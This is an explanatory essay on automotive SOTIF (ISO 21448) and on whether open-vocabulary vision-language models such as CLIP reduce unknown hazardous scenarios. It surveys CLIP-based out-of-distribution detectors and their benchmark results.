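# Open-vocabulary vision-language models and the claim that they shrink the unknown region in driving safety

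## What would it mean for the unknown region to shrink?

ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that arise when every part of a road vehicle works as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call the matching goal the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency can be in the specification, when the designers asked for the wrong behaviour, or in performance, when a component cannot do its job well enough.

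ISO 21448 matters most for driver assistance and automated driving, where cameras and learned software have to interpret whatever appears on the road. Because nobody can list everything that will appear, the standard requires work on both the hazardous situations that the developer has identified and those that nobody has identified.

Since 2021 researchers have had image-recognition models that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures and recognise far more than the fixed class lists of earlier systems. A car with such a model may have fewer unknown dangers left, but whether it does depends on what "unknown" means and how the remaining dangers are measured.

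### Danger without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failures such as a software bug or a dead circuit. ISO 21448 leaves those faults to ISO 26262 and excludes cybersecurity threats, but it includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, according to the scope text of its Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022). *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) lists the causes that ISO 21448 gives as examples: a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, an algorithm that lacks robustness against variations in sensor input, and decision software that behaves unexpectedly. All of these are especially relevant to machine learning. The 2022 edition is still in force, though BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022)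 lists it as under review.

A car with camera-based automatic braking is driving on a country road at dusk in the rain. A sofa has fallen off a trailer and lies in the lane. The camera works, the software runs as written and the brakes are sound. But the detector was trained on pictures of cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and it outputs nothing for the sofa, so the car does not brake.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lays out the chain of cause and effect that underlies the standard, and the sofa example fits each step. The car has a functional insufficiency, a detector that misses too many objects of unfamiliar shape. The insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it, in this case the sofa together with whatever else helps to hide it, such as the rain, the poor light and the odd angle at which it lies. The detector then makes an error, a false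 negative, which leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, an unintended lack of braking. With an obstacle in the lane, this can end in a collision. A miss that lasts one frame is harmless if the car brakes a little harder afterwards, but one that lasts through the whole approach leaves no room to recover.

The standard sorts every relevant scenario by whether it causes hazardous behaviour and whether the developer has identified it. That gives four areas.

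| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown to the developer** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If the sofa never came up in the developer's analysis or tests, the scenario is in area 3, the unknown-unsafe region. If an engineer thinks of it or encounters it on a test drive, it moves to area 2, where the team can estimate its risk and change the design. Once the redesigned car brakes for sofas, the scenario moves to area 1. The developer cannot argue case by case about the scenarios that remain in area 3. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the standard relies on statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

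Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the area a scenario belongs to depends on how the system under test interacts with it. A different detector can therefore move the sofa from one column of the table to the other, even when the road, the sofa and the developer's files are unchanged.

### How web-trained models recognise things

The best known of the web-trained models is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, without anyone having to sort the images into classes. To cover a wide range of concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. They built the query list starting from all words that occur at least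 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

The training task, contrastive pretraining, consists in matching images with their texts. The program draws a batch of $N$ pairs; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, a text encoder turns each text into a vector, and both kinds of vector lie in one shared space and have length one. The program then computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. Of these $N^2$ similarities only $N$ belong to real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs become more similar and the $N^2-N$ false pairs less so, by minimising

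$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\kappa s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\kappa s_{ji}}}\right],
$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor that the program learns along with everything else. The first term is small when image $i$ fits its own text better than all the other texts in the batch, and the second when text $i$ fits its own image better than all the other images.

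After training, the same two encoders can sort images into classes without any labelled examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each resulting phrase into a vector, and a new image gets the label whose vector is most similar to its own. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP used.

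The query set is the finite list of words that the user supplies. Open-vocabulary perception applies the same idea to parts of an image. *Multimodal Foundation Models*, a survey from Microsoft (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes two designs for finding objects. In a two-stage detector, one network proposes regions that may contain objects, and CLIP or a similar model compares each region with the query words. In an end-to-end detector, a single network takes the image and text together and outputs labelled boxes. Open-vocabulary segmentation labels groups of pixels instead of boxes. In all of these designs, a developer can add "sofa" to the query set by typing it, whereas the old detector would have needed labelled pictures of sofas and retraining.

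CLIP's flexibility is limited because it can choose only among the concepts in the classifier the user has set up, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge in their list of its limitations. If the picture shows a sofa and the query set is "car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian", CLIP picks whichever of those four words is most similar to the picture.

### Three senses of "unknown"

In ISO 21448, a scenario is unknown when the developer has not identified it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by certification specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, uses the standard's 2019 draft and describes the term as a matter of prior knowledge about which scenarios will occur in operation. It uses "unknown unknowns" for events whose likelihood, consequences and nature are all uncertain. These definitions concern what people have thought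 of or found, not what the car's software can recognise.

A thing can also be unknown in the sense that the pretraining data contain nothing like it. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which was worse than a simple statistical model working on the raw pixels. When they searched the 400 million pretraining pairs for similar images, they found almost none. They write that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on "a naive assumption" that its dataset is so large that everything will fall within it. They also report that CLIP's performance can be near random when it judges the distance to the nearest car in a photo, and they suspect that the pretraining data hardly contain such a task. CLIP dates from 2021, and later models may well do better on both tasks, but these results still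 show that a web-scale dataset can lack examples of ordinary things.

The remaining sense concerns the query set. Before vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, researchers called a situation open-set when a system met a class missing from its *training* data. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue that for a vision-language model the relevant list is the query set, so an open-set situation arises whenever the model meets an object that the query set does not contain. If the model then gives the object the name of something on the list, it has made an open-set error. This sense applies to contrastive models such as CLIP, which score how well images and texts match. Generative vision-language models, which write text about an image, can name things that nobody listed.

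Research terminology makes these senses easy to confuse. *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes between open-set learning, where a model has to reject unknown classes without naming them, zero-shot learning, where it has to name classes it never saw in training, and out-of-distribution detection, where it has to detect data that differ from the training data. In work on CLIP, though, "out-of-distribution" usually means outside the class list of the task at hand, even for an object that may appear in thousands of pretraining pictures.

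An object can be unknown in one sense and familiar in the others. CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included sofas, because the web is full of them, but "sofa" may be missing from a driving system's query set, and the developer may or may not have thought of furniture on the road. The names of the MNIST digits were in the query set and the researchers knew the test well, but the pretraining data contained almost nothing like the MNIST images. A third example is a delivery van with a life-size picture of a person on its rear doors. "Person" is in any driving system's query set, and web collections contain plenty of printed images of people. But if nobody on the development team has considered such vans, the scenario is still unknown in the only sense that ISO 21448 uses.

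Now suppose the developer replaces the old detector with an open-vocabulary model. The new model detects the sofa, which nobody on the team ever considered, and the car brakes. The scenario has moved from area 3 to area 4 (unknown and not hazardous). Drivers on that road are safer, but the developer has learned nothing and the scenario is still unknown.

Because nobody has recorded the sofa as a scenario, no test covers it, and the next software update could move it back to area 3 without anyone noticing. The developer also can't cite it as evidence, because someone has to identify a scenario before making an argument about it. A model that stores its output can help. If the car logs "sofa, in lane", the scenario becomes known when an engineer reads the log.

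### Number, rate and risk

A claim that the unknown region has shrunk must specify the unit of measurement. The standard's diagram shows regions as areas, and Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. A large area 3 full of scenarios that each occur once a century may be less dangerous than a small one with a single scenario that occurs weekly.

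Numbers of scenarios have a further weakness, which is that they depend on how finely one cuts. "A sofa in the lane" is one scenario, or it is three if one separates day, dusk and night. A better measure for the purpose is the unknown-unsafe rate, the number of hazardous events per kilometre that come from scenarios the developer had not identified before release. Let $U$ be the set of those scenarios. For each scenario $s$ in $U$, let $r_s$ be the number of times per kilometre that a vehicle encounters it, and $p_s$ the probability of hazardous behaviour in such an encounter. Then the rate is

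$$
\lambda = \sum_{s \in U} r_s\, p_s .
$$

Splitting the sofa scenario into day, dusk and night leaves this sum unchanged. Scenarios in area 4 contribute nothing, because their $p_s$ is zero. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard distinguishes between being in a scenario and meeting a triggering condition there, and the two factors reflect this distinction. Being in the scenario and meeting the condition are generally not independent (wet roads and poor visibility tend to occur together), and the definition allows for this because $p_s$ is a probability within the scenario.

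Risk depends on the severity of an occurrence as well as its frequency, according to the aviation definition that Delseny and colleagues quote. If $h_s$ is the average harm from a hazardous event in scenario $s$, the risk from unidentified scenarios is $\sum_{s \in U} r_s\, p_s\, h_s$.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. An old detector fails on 10 types of object that the developer has not identified. Vehicles meet each type once per 10 million km, and every encounter is assumed to produce hazardous behaviour, so the rate is $10 \times 0.1 = 1.0$ event per million km. A new, web-trained detector fails on only 2 of the 10 types, but it mistakes pictures of people on the backs of vehicles for pedestrians, which the old one did not, and the car brakes hard for no reason. Nobody has identified this failure either, and vehicles meet such pictures once per million km.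 The new rate is $2 \times 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.2$ events per million km.

Estimating risk requires weighting each type of error by the harm it does. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking among hazardous behaviours, since another vehicle may run into the car from behind. Suppose such braking does one unit of harm on average, and failing to brake for an object does five.

| Measure, for scenarios the developer has not identified | Old detector | New detector |
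|---|---|---|
| Number of hazardous scenarios | 10 | 3 |
| Hazardous events per million km | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Harm per million km (invented weights) | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Area 3 has shrunk by 70% by number, but the rate has risen by 20%. The harm has fallen by more than half, but only because the two kinds of event are weighted differently. If they did equal harm, it would also have risen by 20%. The result for the rate also depends on a single figure, how often vehicles meet the pictures. If they met them 0.8 times per million km, the rate would not have changed.

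So the number of unknown hazardous scenarios is a poor guide to either of the other two measures. Birkemeyer and colleagues write that minimising it lowers risk, which is true as long as scenarios only leave the set. When a developer replaces the perception model, some scenarios leave and others enter, and those that enter may occur more often. Reichenbächer and colleagues state the standard's goal for area 3 in terms of probability, which is closer to $\lambda$.

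If an engineer hears about the pictures a week before release and records them, the scenario moves to area 2 and the unknown-unsafe rate drops from 1.2 to 0.2, although the car behaves exactly as before. The drop is appropriate because the developer now has a hazard to evaluate and, if necessary, remove. But the rate can fall because the model improved or because people identified more hazards without it, so anyone who credits the model has to hold that other work constant.

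All this assumes that the figures are known, but $U$ consists of the scenarios that nobody has listed. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are to occur, so an assessor would have to estimate the rate from driving data.

### Two claims that could be false

The optimistic view, here called the *shrinkage claim*, is that web-scale pretraining lowers the unknown-unsafe rate $\lambda$. Testing it means comparing two versions of the same driving function on the same roads, one with a web-trained perception model and one without, after the same effort to identify scenarios in advance. If $\lambda$ stays level or rises, the claim is false, no matter how many objects the new model can name.

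The *relocation claim* is that pretraining mainly changes *which* scenarios are unknown and unsafe. To define "mainly", we can sum all the decreases in $r_s p_s$ that the new model brings across the unidentified scenarios, and separately sum all the increases. The smaller sum is the amount of hazard that moved, and the difference between the sums is the net change. Relocation dominates when the amount that moved exceeds the net change, which happens when the smaller sum is more than half the larger. In the invented example, the decreases total 0.8 and the increases total 1.0 per million km, so relocation dominates. This threshold is a convention, but any reasonable one makes the claim refutable. If the new model removed 0.8 and added only 0.1, for example, most of the removed hazard would have been eliminated rather than relocated.

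Relocation and shrinkage can both be true or both be false. In the example, only relocation is true. If a model removed 1.0 and added 0.9, both would be true, and a developer could honestly report a small improvement together with an almost entirely new set of dangers. Both are false if the model adds much and removes little, or if it changes nothing.

The closest parallel to this disagreement in vision-language research is a dispute over the term "open-set". Li and colleagues describe the arrival of CLIP as a move "from closed-set to open-set models", because its text encoder places all textual concepts in the same space as images, so recognition no longer needs a vocabulary fixed in advance. Miller and colleagues ask whether training on internet-scale data makes vision-language models inherently open-set. They answer "a clear no", based on tests of thirteen models, and argue that the finite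 query set reintroduces the closed-set assumption.

This disagreement is partly about words. Li and colleagues mean that a user can change the list of queries at will, while Miller and colleagues mean that the world contains things that are not on the list. Both are right, but the second point matters more for a car, because when the sofa appears, the car is using a list that somebody chose earlier.

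Neither paper is about driving or settles which of the two claims is true. Miller and colleagues show that unknowns in the third sense remain after web-scale pretraining, but the unknown-unsafe rate also depends on what the car does after the error. A detector that labels the sofa "car" has made an open-set error, but the vehicle will probably stop in time. If the query set includes "plastic bag" and the detector gives the sofa that label, the vehicle may drive on.

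## How does a CLIP-based detector flag an image outside its list?

If a sofa matches none of a car's query words well, software may be able to detect the poor match and raise an alarm instead of labeling the sofa "plastic bag". Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Since 2021 they have built detectors on CLIP, most of which need little more than the names of the known classes. Each detector computes one number per image from the similarities between the image and a set of words, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. The methods differ mainly in which words they use.

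Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of the images of known classes pass as known. FPR95, the false positive rate at this setting, is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. Researchers count "known" as the positive result, so a false positive here is a missed unknown, not a false alarm. The other common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen known image a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

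### Supplying names for the unknown

The simplest way to flag a sofa is to add "sofa" to the names CLIP compares with the image and treat a match as an alarm. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) did this by giving CLIP candidate names for the unknown classes along with the known ones, and using the total probability of the candidate names as the OOD score. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, object that nobody has such a list in practice.

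Their own method, ZOC, generates the candidate names separately for each image. They used captioned photographs to train a text generator on top of CLIP's image encoder. At each position in the caption, ZOC keeps several of the most probable words rather than only the best one, because variety matters more here than a good sentence. CLIP then compares the image with the known class names and these candidates, and the OOD score is the share of probability that CLIP assigns to the candidates.

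In one of the paper's examples, the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image shows a boat. The generator produces words that fit the picture better than any of the six class names, so ZOC flags the image even though the generator doesn't produce the word "boat".

ZOC works less well with a long list of known classes. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and found an FPR95 of 85.2%. They suggest that the generator fails to produce useful names when so many classes are known. Nothing prevents the generator from producing a synonym for a known class, either.

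### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, dropped the candidate names altogether. Their method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), uses only the known classes. For an image $x$, let $s_i$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase "this is a photo of a" followed by the name of class $i$. With $K$ known classes, the score is

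$$
S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}} .
$$

This function, the softmax, turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to one, and MCM uses the largest share as its score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between similarities affect the shares. A low score means no class stands out, so the detector flags the image.

Take three known classes, pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a temperature of 0.01. A picture of a pedestrian has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.21. Dividing by 0.01 gives 30, 22 and 21, so "pedestrian" has $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times the weight of "cyclist" and $e^9 \approx 8{,}103$ times the weight of "car". Its share is

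$$
\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}+e^{-9}} \approx 0.9995 .
$$

A picture of something unknown has similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22, so its top share is $1/(1+e^{-1}+e^{-2}) \approx 0.67$. Any threshold between the two scores separates the images. Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1 in most experiments, which would give the two images scores of 0.352 and 0.337. A threshold can still separate scores this close, because only their order matters.

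In this example, the raw similarities, 0.30 and 0.24, would also have worked. With real images they often don't, because the highest similarities of known and unknown images overlap, especially when there are many classes. Ming and colleagues observed a more reliable difference between the two. An unknown image tends to have about the same similarity to every class, while a known image has one class that stands out. The softmax measures how far the best class stands out from the rest. Ming and colleagues prove that, if unknown images behave this way, a softmax with a high enough temperature misses no more of them than the raw maximum does. On ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, adding the softmax lowered FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%.

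This gain has a cost, which De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, work out. At a high temperature the score is approximately

$$
S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_i s_i-\operatorname{mean}_i s_i\right),
$$

so it depends on the gap between the best class and the average, which they call sharpness. It does not depend on how well the best class fits in absolute terms, which they call level. At any temperature, adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the score unchanged. An image with similarities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.11, which fits all three classes badly, therefore gets exactly the same 0.9995 as the pedestrian.

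How much this matters depends on the known classes. With 200 bird species as the known classes, De la Jara and colleagues report an FPR95 of 23% for MCM and 2% for the raw maximum. Ming and colleagues' own results show a smaller gap with cat and dog breeds as the known classes, where MCM accepts 1.7% of unknown images and the raw maximum accepts 0.14%.

The standard test treats the ImageNet-1k classes as known and draws its OOD images from iNaturalist (nature photographs), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Averaged over these four collections, MCM reached 90.8% AUROC and 42.7% FPR95 with CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, and 91.5% and 38.2% with the larger CLIP-L/14. These were strong results in 2022. MOS, a detector that requires fine-tuning on the known classes, had 90.1% and 40.0%.

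Detection gets much worse as the class list grows. MCM's FPR95 on the same four collections was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes as the known classes and 32.6% with 100. A driving system with a dozen classes may therefore do better than MCM did with ImageNet-1k, if its classes are as distinct and its pictures as clear as ImageNet's.

### Words that mean "something else"

MCM can establish only that no known class stands out. Later methods went back to giving CLIP something besides the known classes to match. For CLIPN, published in 2023, Wang and colleagues used auxiliary data to train an additional text encoder to represent phrases such as "not containing a dog". An image that fits these "no" phrases better than the ordinary ones is probably unknown. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-1k, CLIPN has 93.1% AUROC and 31.1% FPR95.

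NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, needs no additional encoder. It collects thousands of ordinary words that have little to do with the known classes, called negative labels, and adds them to the comparison. The words come from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For each candidate word, the program computes the text vector's distance from the vectors of all known class names and notes how near the closest ones are. (It uses the 5th percentile and not the minimum, so that one unusual class name cannot disqualify a word.) It then keeps the 10,000 words that are farthest away. The score is the share that the known classes hold together:

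$$
S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j/\tau}},
$$

where $\tilde s_j$ is the similarity between the image and negative label $j$, $M$ is the number of negative labels, and $\tau$ is 0.01. Adding up all the known classes has the advantage that confusion between two of them, such as husky and malamute, does no harm.

With a single negative label, detection depends on how well the label fits the unknown object. The earlier unknown image had similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 to the known classes. If the added label has a similarity of 0.28, it gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of the best known class, and the known classes' share falls to 0.03. If the label's similarity is only 0.20, their share stays at 0.99 and the detector accepts the image as known.

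With 10,000 negative labels, even poor matches add up. Suppose the picture of the pedestrian has a similarity of 0.20 to every negative label. Each label has a negligible weight, but together they reduce the known classes' share from almost 1 to 0.69. Jiang and colleagues limit this effect by splitting the labels into 100 groups of 100, computing a score in each group and averaging the scores, which gives the pedestrian 0.995. The unknown image, with the same similarity to every negative label, gets 0.45. A large number of poorly matching labels can therefore expose an unknown image if its match with the known classes is weak.

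The method cannot flag an unknown object that looks like a known class unless several negative labels fit the object better than the class name does. A shop-window mannequin whose similarity scores match the pedestrian's would also get 0.995. One better-fitting negative label would not be enough to flag it, because each label affects only its own group and can lower the average by at most one hundredth.

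Jiang and colleagues also explain mathematically why more labels should help. Suppose a known image matches each label with probability $p_1$ and an unknown image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently for each label. With $M$ labels, the expected difference in the number of matches is $M(p_2-p_1)$, which grows in proportion to $M$, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. If $p_1=0.01$ and $p_2=0.02$, 100 labels give an average of 1 match for the known image and 2 for the unknown one, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14.

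The argument holds only as long as new words bring new information and fit unknown images better than known ones. On ImageNet-1k, FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 26.6% with 20,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. The choice of words also matters, since 10,000 random WordNet words gave 34.7%.

With its standard settings, NegLabel averaged 94.2% AUROC and 25.4% FPR95, but its results varied widely between datasets. It missed 1.9% of the unknown images on iNaturalist and 43.6% on Textures, likely because WordNet contains many plant names and far fewer words for how a surface looks.

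De la Jara and colleagues tested this dependence on the word list by changing the known classes. The words selected for the new classes overlapped by about 90% with those for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, these words lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes, and by 38.4 points on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The CIFAR-100 result seems to depend on the set-up, since *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower FPR95 for NegLabel than for MCM on that dataset. For MNIST, most English nouns are of little use for telling a handwritten digit from anything else.

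### Repairing the word list

A negative label can also do harm by fitting a known image. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) identifies three ways this happens and gives measured similarities for an example of each. A picture of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy", because CLIP tends to score more specific terms higher. A picture of a beach scores 0.275 for "beach" and 0.315 for "costa rica", although it was not taken there. A picture of a bee on a flower scores 0.302 for "bee" and 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower", and both labels are correct.

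NegRefine uses a language model to identify and remove unsuitable words, namely proper nouns and subcategories of known classes. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, almost a quarter of the list. For pictures with several objects, NegRefine also tries combined phrases. For example, "bee and tickseed sunflower" fits one picture with a score of 0.344, clearly better than the flower alone, which is evidence that the picture contains a bee. If adding a known class doesn't improve the fit, that class is probably absent.

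*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these errors to how NegLabel selects its words. NegLabel compares candidate words with class names, but CLIP was trained to match images with texts, not texts with each other. A word can therefore be far from a class name and still close to pictures of that class. In one case, the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, scored higher than "triceratops" on a picture of a triceratops.

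The InterNeg method averages the image vectors of 16 training pictures per class. It accepts a word as a negative label only if, for every class, the word is farther from that average than the class's own name is. The method therefore needs pictures as well as class names, although it does not train on the pictures. The later method *TINS* (2026) selects its negative labels from sampled training pictures in the same way.

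InterNeg also adds negative labels while it runs. When an image looks clearly unknown, the program searches for an artificial "word" whose text vector is as close as possible to the image's vector, and adds it to the list. In Xu and colleagues' breakdown, better word selection alone lowers FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1%, and the artificial words lower it further to 14.0%. Almost nine tenths of the improvement over NegLabel therefore comes from using test images.

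Hu and colleagues go further and question whether text vectors should stand for classes at all. In CLIP's shared space, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, a phenomenon known as the modality gap. Suppose one had labelled pictures and looked for the vector $w_y$ that best represents each class $y$ among images. Hu and colleagues prove that this vector is a weighted combination of image vectors, normalised to length one. If $r_y$ is the text vector of the class name and $P(r_y)$ its projection onto the space that the image vectors span, then

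$$
\sum_y \lVert r_y-w_y\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_y 2\bigl(1-\lVert P(r_y)\rVert\bigr).
$$

The part of a text vector that lies outside the image space can never match anything in it, so the paper concludes that better phrasing cannot close the gap. The theorem does not fully support this conclusion. CLIP-B/16 vectors have 512 components, so if 512 of the image vectors are linearly independent, they span the whole space and the theorem's lower bound is zero. The case for the method therefore has to rest on the experiments.

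The method starts with NegLabel's text vectors and moves them towards incoming images. It uses images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 to adjust the vectors of the known classes, and images with a score of at most 0.05 to adjust those of the unknown classes. Images with scores in between don't change any vectors.

### From benchmark scores to alarms

The table shows the progress on the standard test, with every method using CLIP-B/16. The last two columns give results on the near-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, where the unknown classes resemble the known ones. The MCM and NegLabel results in those columns come from Hu and colleagues' comparison.

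| Method | AUROC, four collections | FPR95, four collections | AUROC, near-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (2022) | 90.8% | 42.7% | 60.1% | 79.0% |
| NegLabel (2024) | 94.2% | 25.4% | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| InterNeg (2026) | 97.4% | 14.0% | 82.2% | 65.4% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | 97.8% | 12.8% | 85.8% | 52.9% |

The best FPR95 on the four collections has fallen by more than two thirds in four years. On the near-OOD sets, the strongest of these methods still accepts more than half of the unknown images.

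The number of false alarms for each unknown detected depends on how rare unknowns are. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something outside the list. A threshold that passes 95% of known images flags the other 5%, which makes about 500 false alarms whichever method is used, because FPR95 fixes that rate in advance. The probability of flagging the single unknown image is 0.57 under MCM, 0.75 under NegLabel and 0.87 under Hu and colleagues' method, or 0.47 if the image belongs to a near-OOD class. NegLabel would therefore raise about 670 false alarms for every unknown it detects. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 10,000 in about 17 minutes, so the alarm would go off every two seconds on average, though the alarms would come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike.

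No driver or automated system can brake for 500 false alarms in 17 minutes, so a developer would have to lower the threshold. FPR95 doesn't measure how many unknowns the detector would then miss, but AUROC allows a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that, on a suitable scale, the scores of known and unknown images follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart. AUROC then equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the detector flags an unknown with probability $\Phi(d-z)$. Here $z$ is 1.64 if the detector flags 5% of known images, and 3.72 if it flags one in 10,000.

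| Method | Unknowns flagged at 500 false alarms, measured | At 500 false alarms, estimated | At one false alarm, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| NegLabel | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

The estimate agrees well with the available measurements. The last column depends on the extreme tails of the curves, where the assumption may fail badly, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude at best. A system could also do better by combining many frames of the same object. Still, a detector with an AUROC of 97.8% could miss four out of five unknowns when false alarms are as rare as unknowns.

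Rare unknowns are also a problem for the two 2026 methods, because they learn from the unknown images they encounter. Xu and colleagues tested InterNeg with known images outnumbering unknown ones by up to 1,000 to 1, and it still outperformed AdaNeg, an earlier method that also adapts during the test. At that ratio the test contained only ten unknown images, and a rate of one in 10,000 is ten times lower. At that lower rate, if just one known image in 1,000 scored below 0.05, Hu and colleagues' method would adjust its "unknown" vectors with ten known images for each real unknown. Their published figures are not enough to tell how well the method would then work on the road.

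### What a good score is evidence of

As Ming and colleagues state, the images in these tests are "out of distribution" only relative to the task's class list. The four collections contain plants, rooms and textures that people photograph, name and put on the web, so CLIP's pretraining very probably covered most of them. A low FPR95 therefore shows that CLIP can separate one set of nameable categories from another, not that a detector would flag an object absent from the pretraining data. The detector might well flag such an object because it matches every class equally badly, but these benchmarks don't measure how often that happens.

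There is some evidence that MCM fails when CLIP's training is a poor guide. When De la Jara and colleagues used satellite images or line drawings as the known classes, MCM performed close to chance, because no class scored clearly above the others even for known images. This is only an indirect test, since the known images were the ones unfamiliar to CLIP. It does show that MCM's score can become meaningless and that the score alone doesn't reveal when this has happened.

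The figures overstate how cleanly the detector separates even named categories. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier manual check of 400 images per collection, which found that 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images show one of the ImageNet classes. Their own check of SUN found 26.2%. If the Places figure is right, a detector that handled known objects correctly would accept about 95% of the Places images that show a known class, so its FPR95 on Places would be about 57% or higher. Hu and colleagues report 28.6%. Their detector must therefore be rejecting at least half of the Places images that show a known class, perhaps because a photograph of a whole scene looks different from ImageNet's pictures of single objects. The benchmark counts each of these rejections as a success.

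On four cleaner collections, NegRefine has 91.8% AUROC and 30.1% FPR95, compared with 89.3% and 35.1% for NegLabel. On NINCO, which researchers built to contain no ImageNet classes, NegRefine still accepts 62% of the images.

The ranking of the methods doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks either. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors with seventeen sets of known classes, and each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model changed the best method in 7 of 13 comparisons. The team proposes a guard that computes sharpness and level as well as the original score, then scores the image by whichever of the three is most unusual for a known image. Adding the guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 on five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%. They also advise testing a detector again whenever the class list or the model changes. A detector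 used in a car therefore needs to be tested with the car's own classes and camera, even if it has already been benchmarked on ImageNet.

One can object that this asks too much of an OOD detector. A classifier in use has a fixed list of labels, and the detector only needs to determine whether any of them applies. If a sofa is in the lane and "sofa" isn't on the list, the thousands of sofas in the pretraining data help the car only if something warns the planner not to trust the label "plastic bag". A detector that flags images outside the list provides that warning, and Ming and colleagues call it a "safeguard" for the classifier. By this standard, familiarity from pretraining is an advantage because it lets CLIP distinguish the sofa from a bag.

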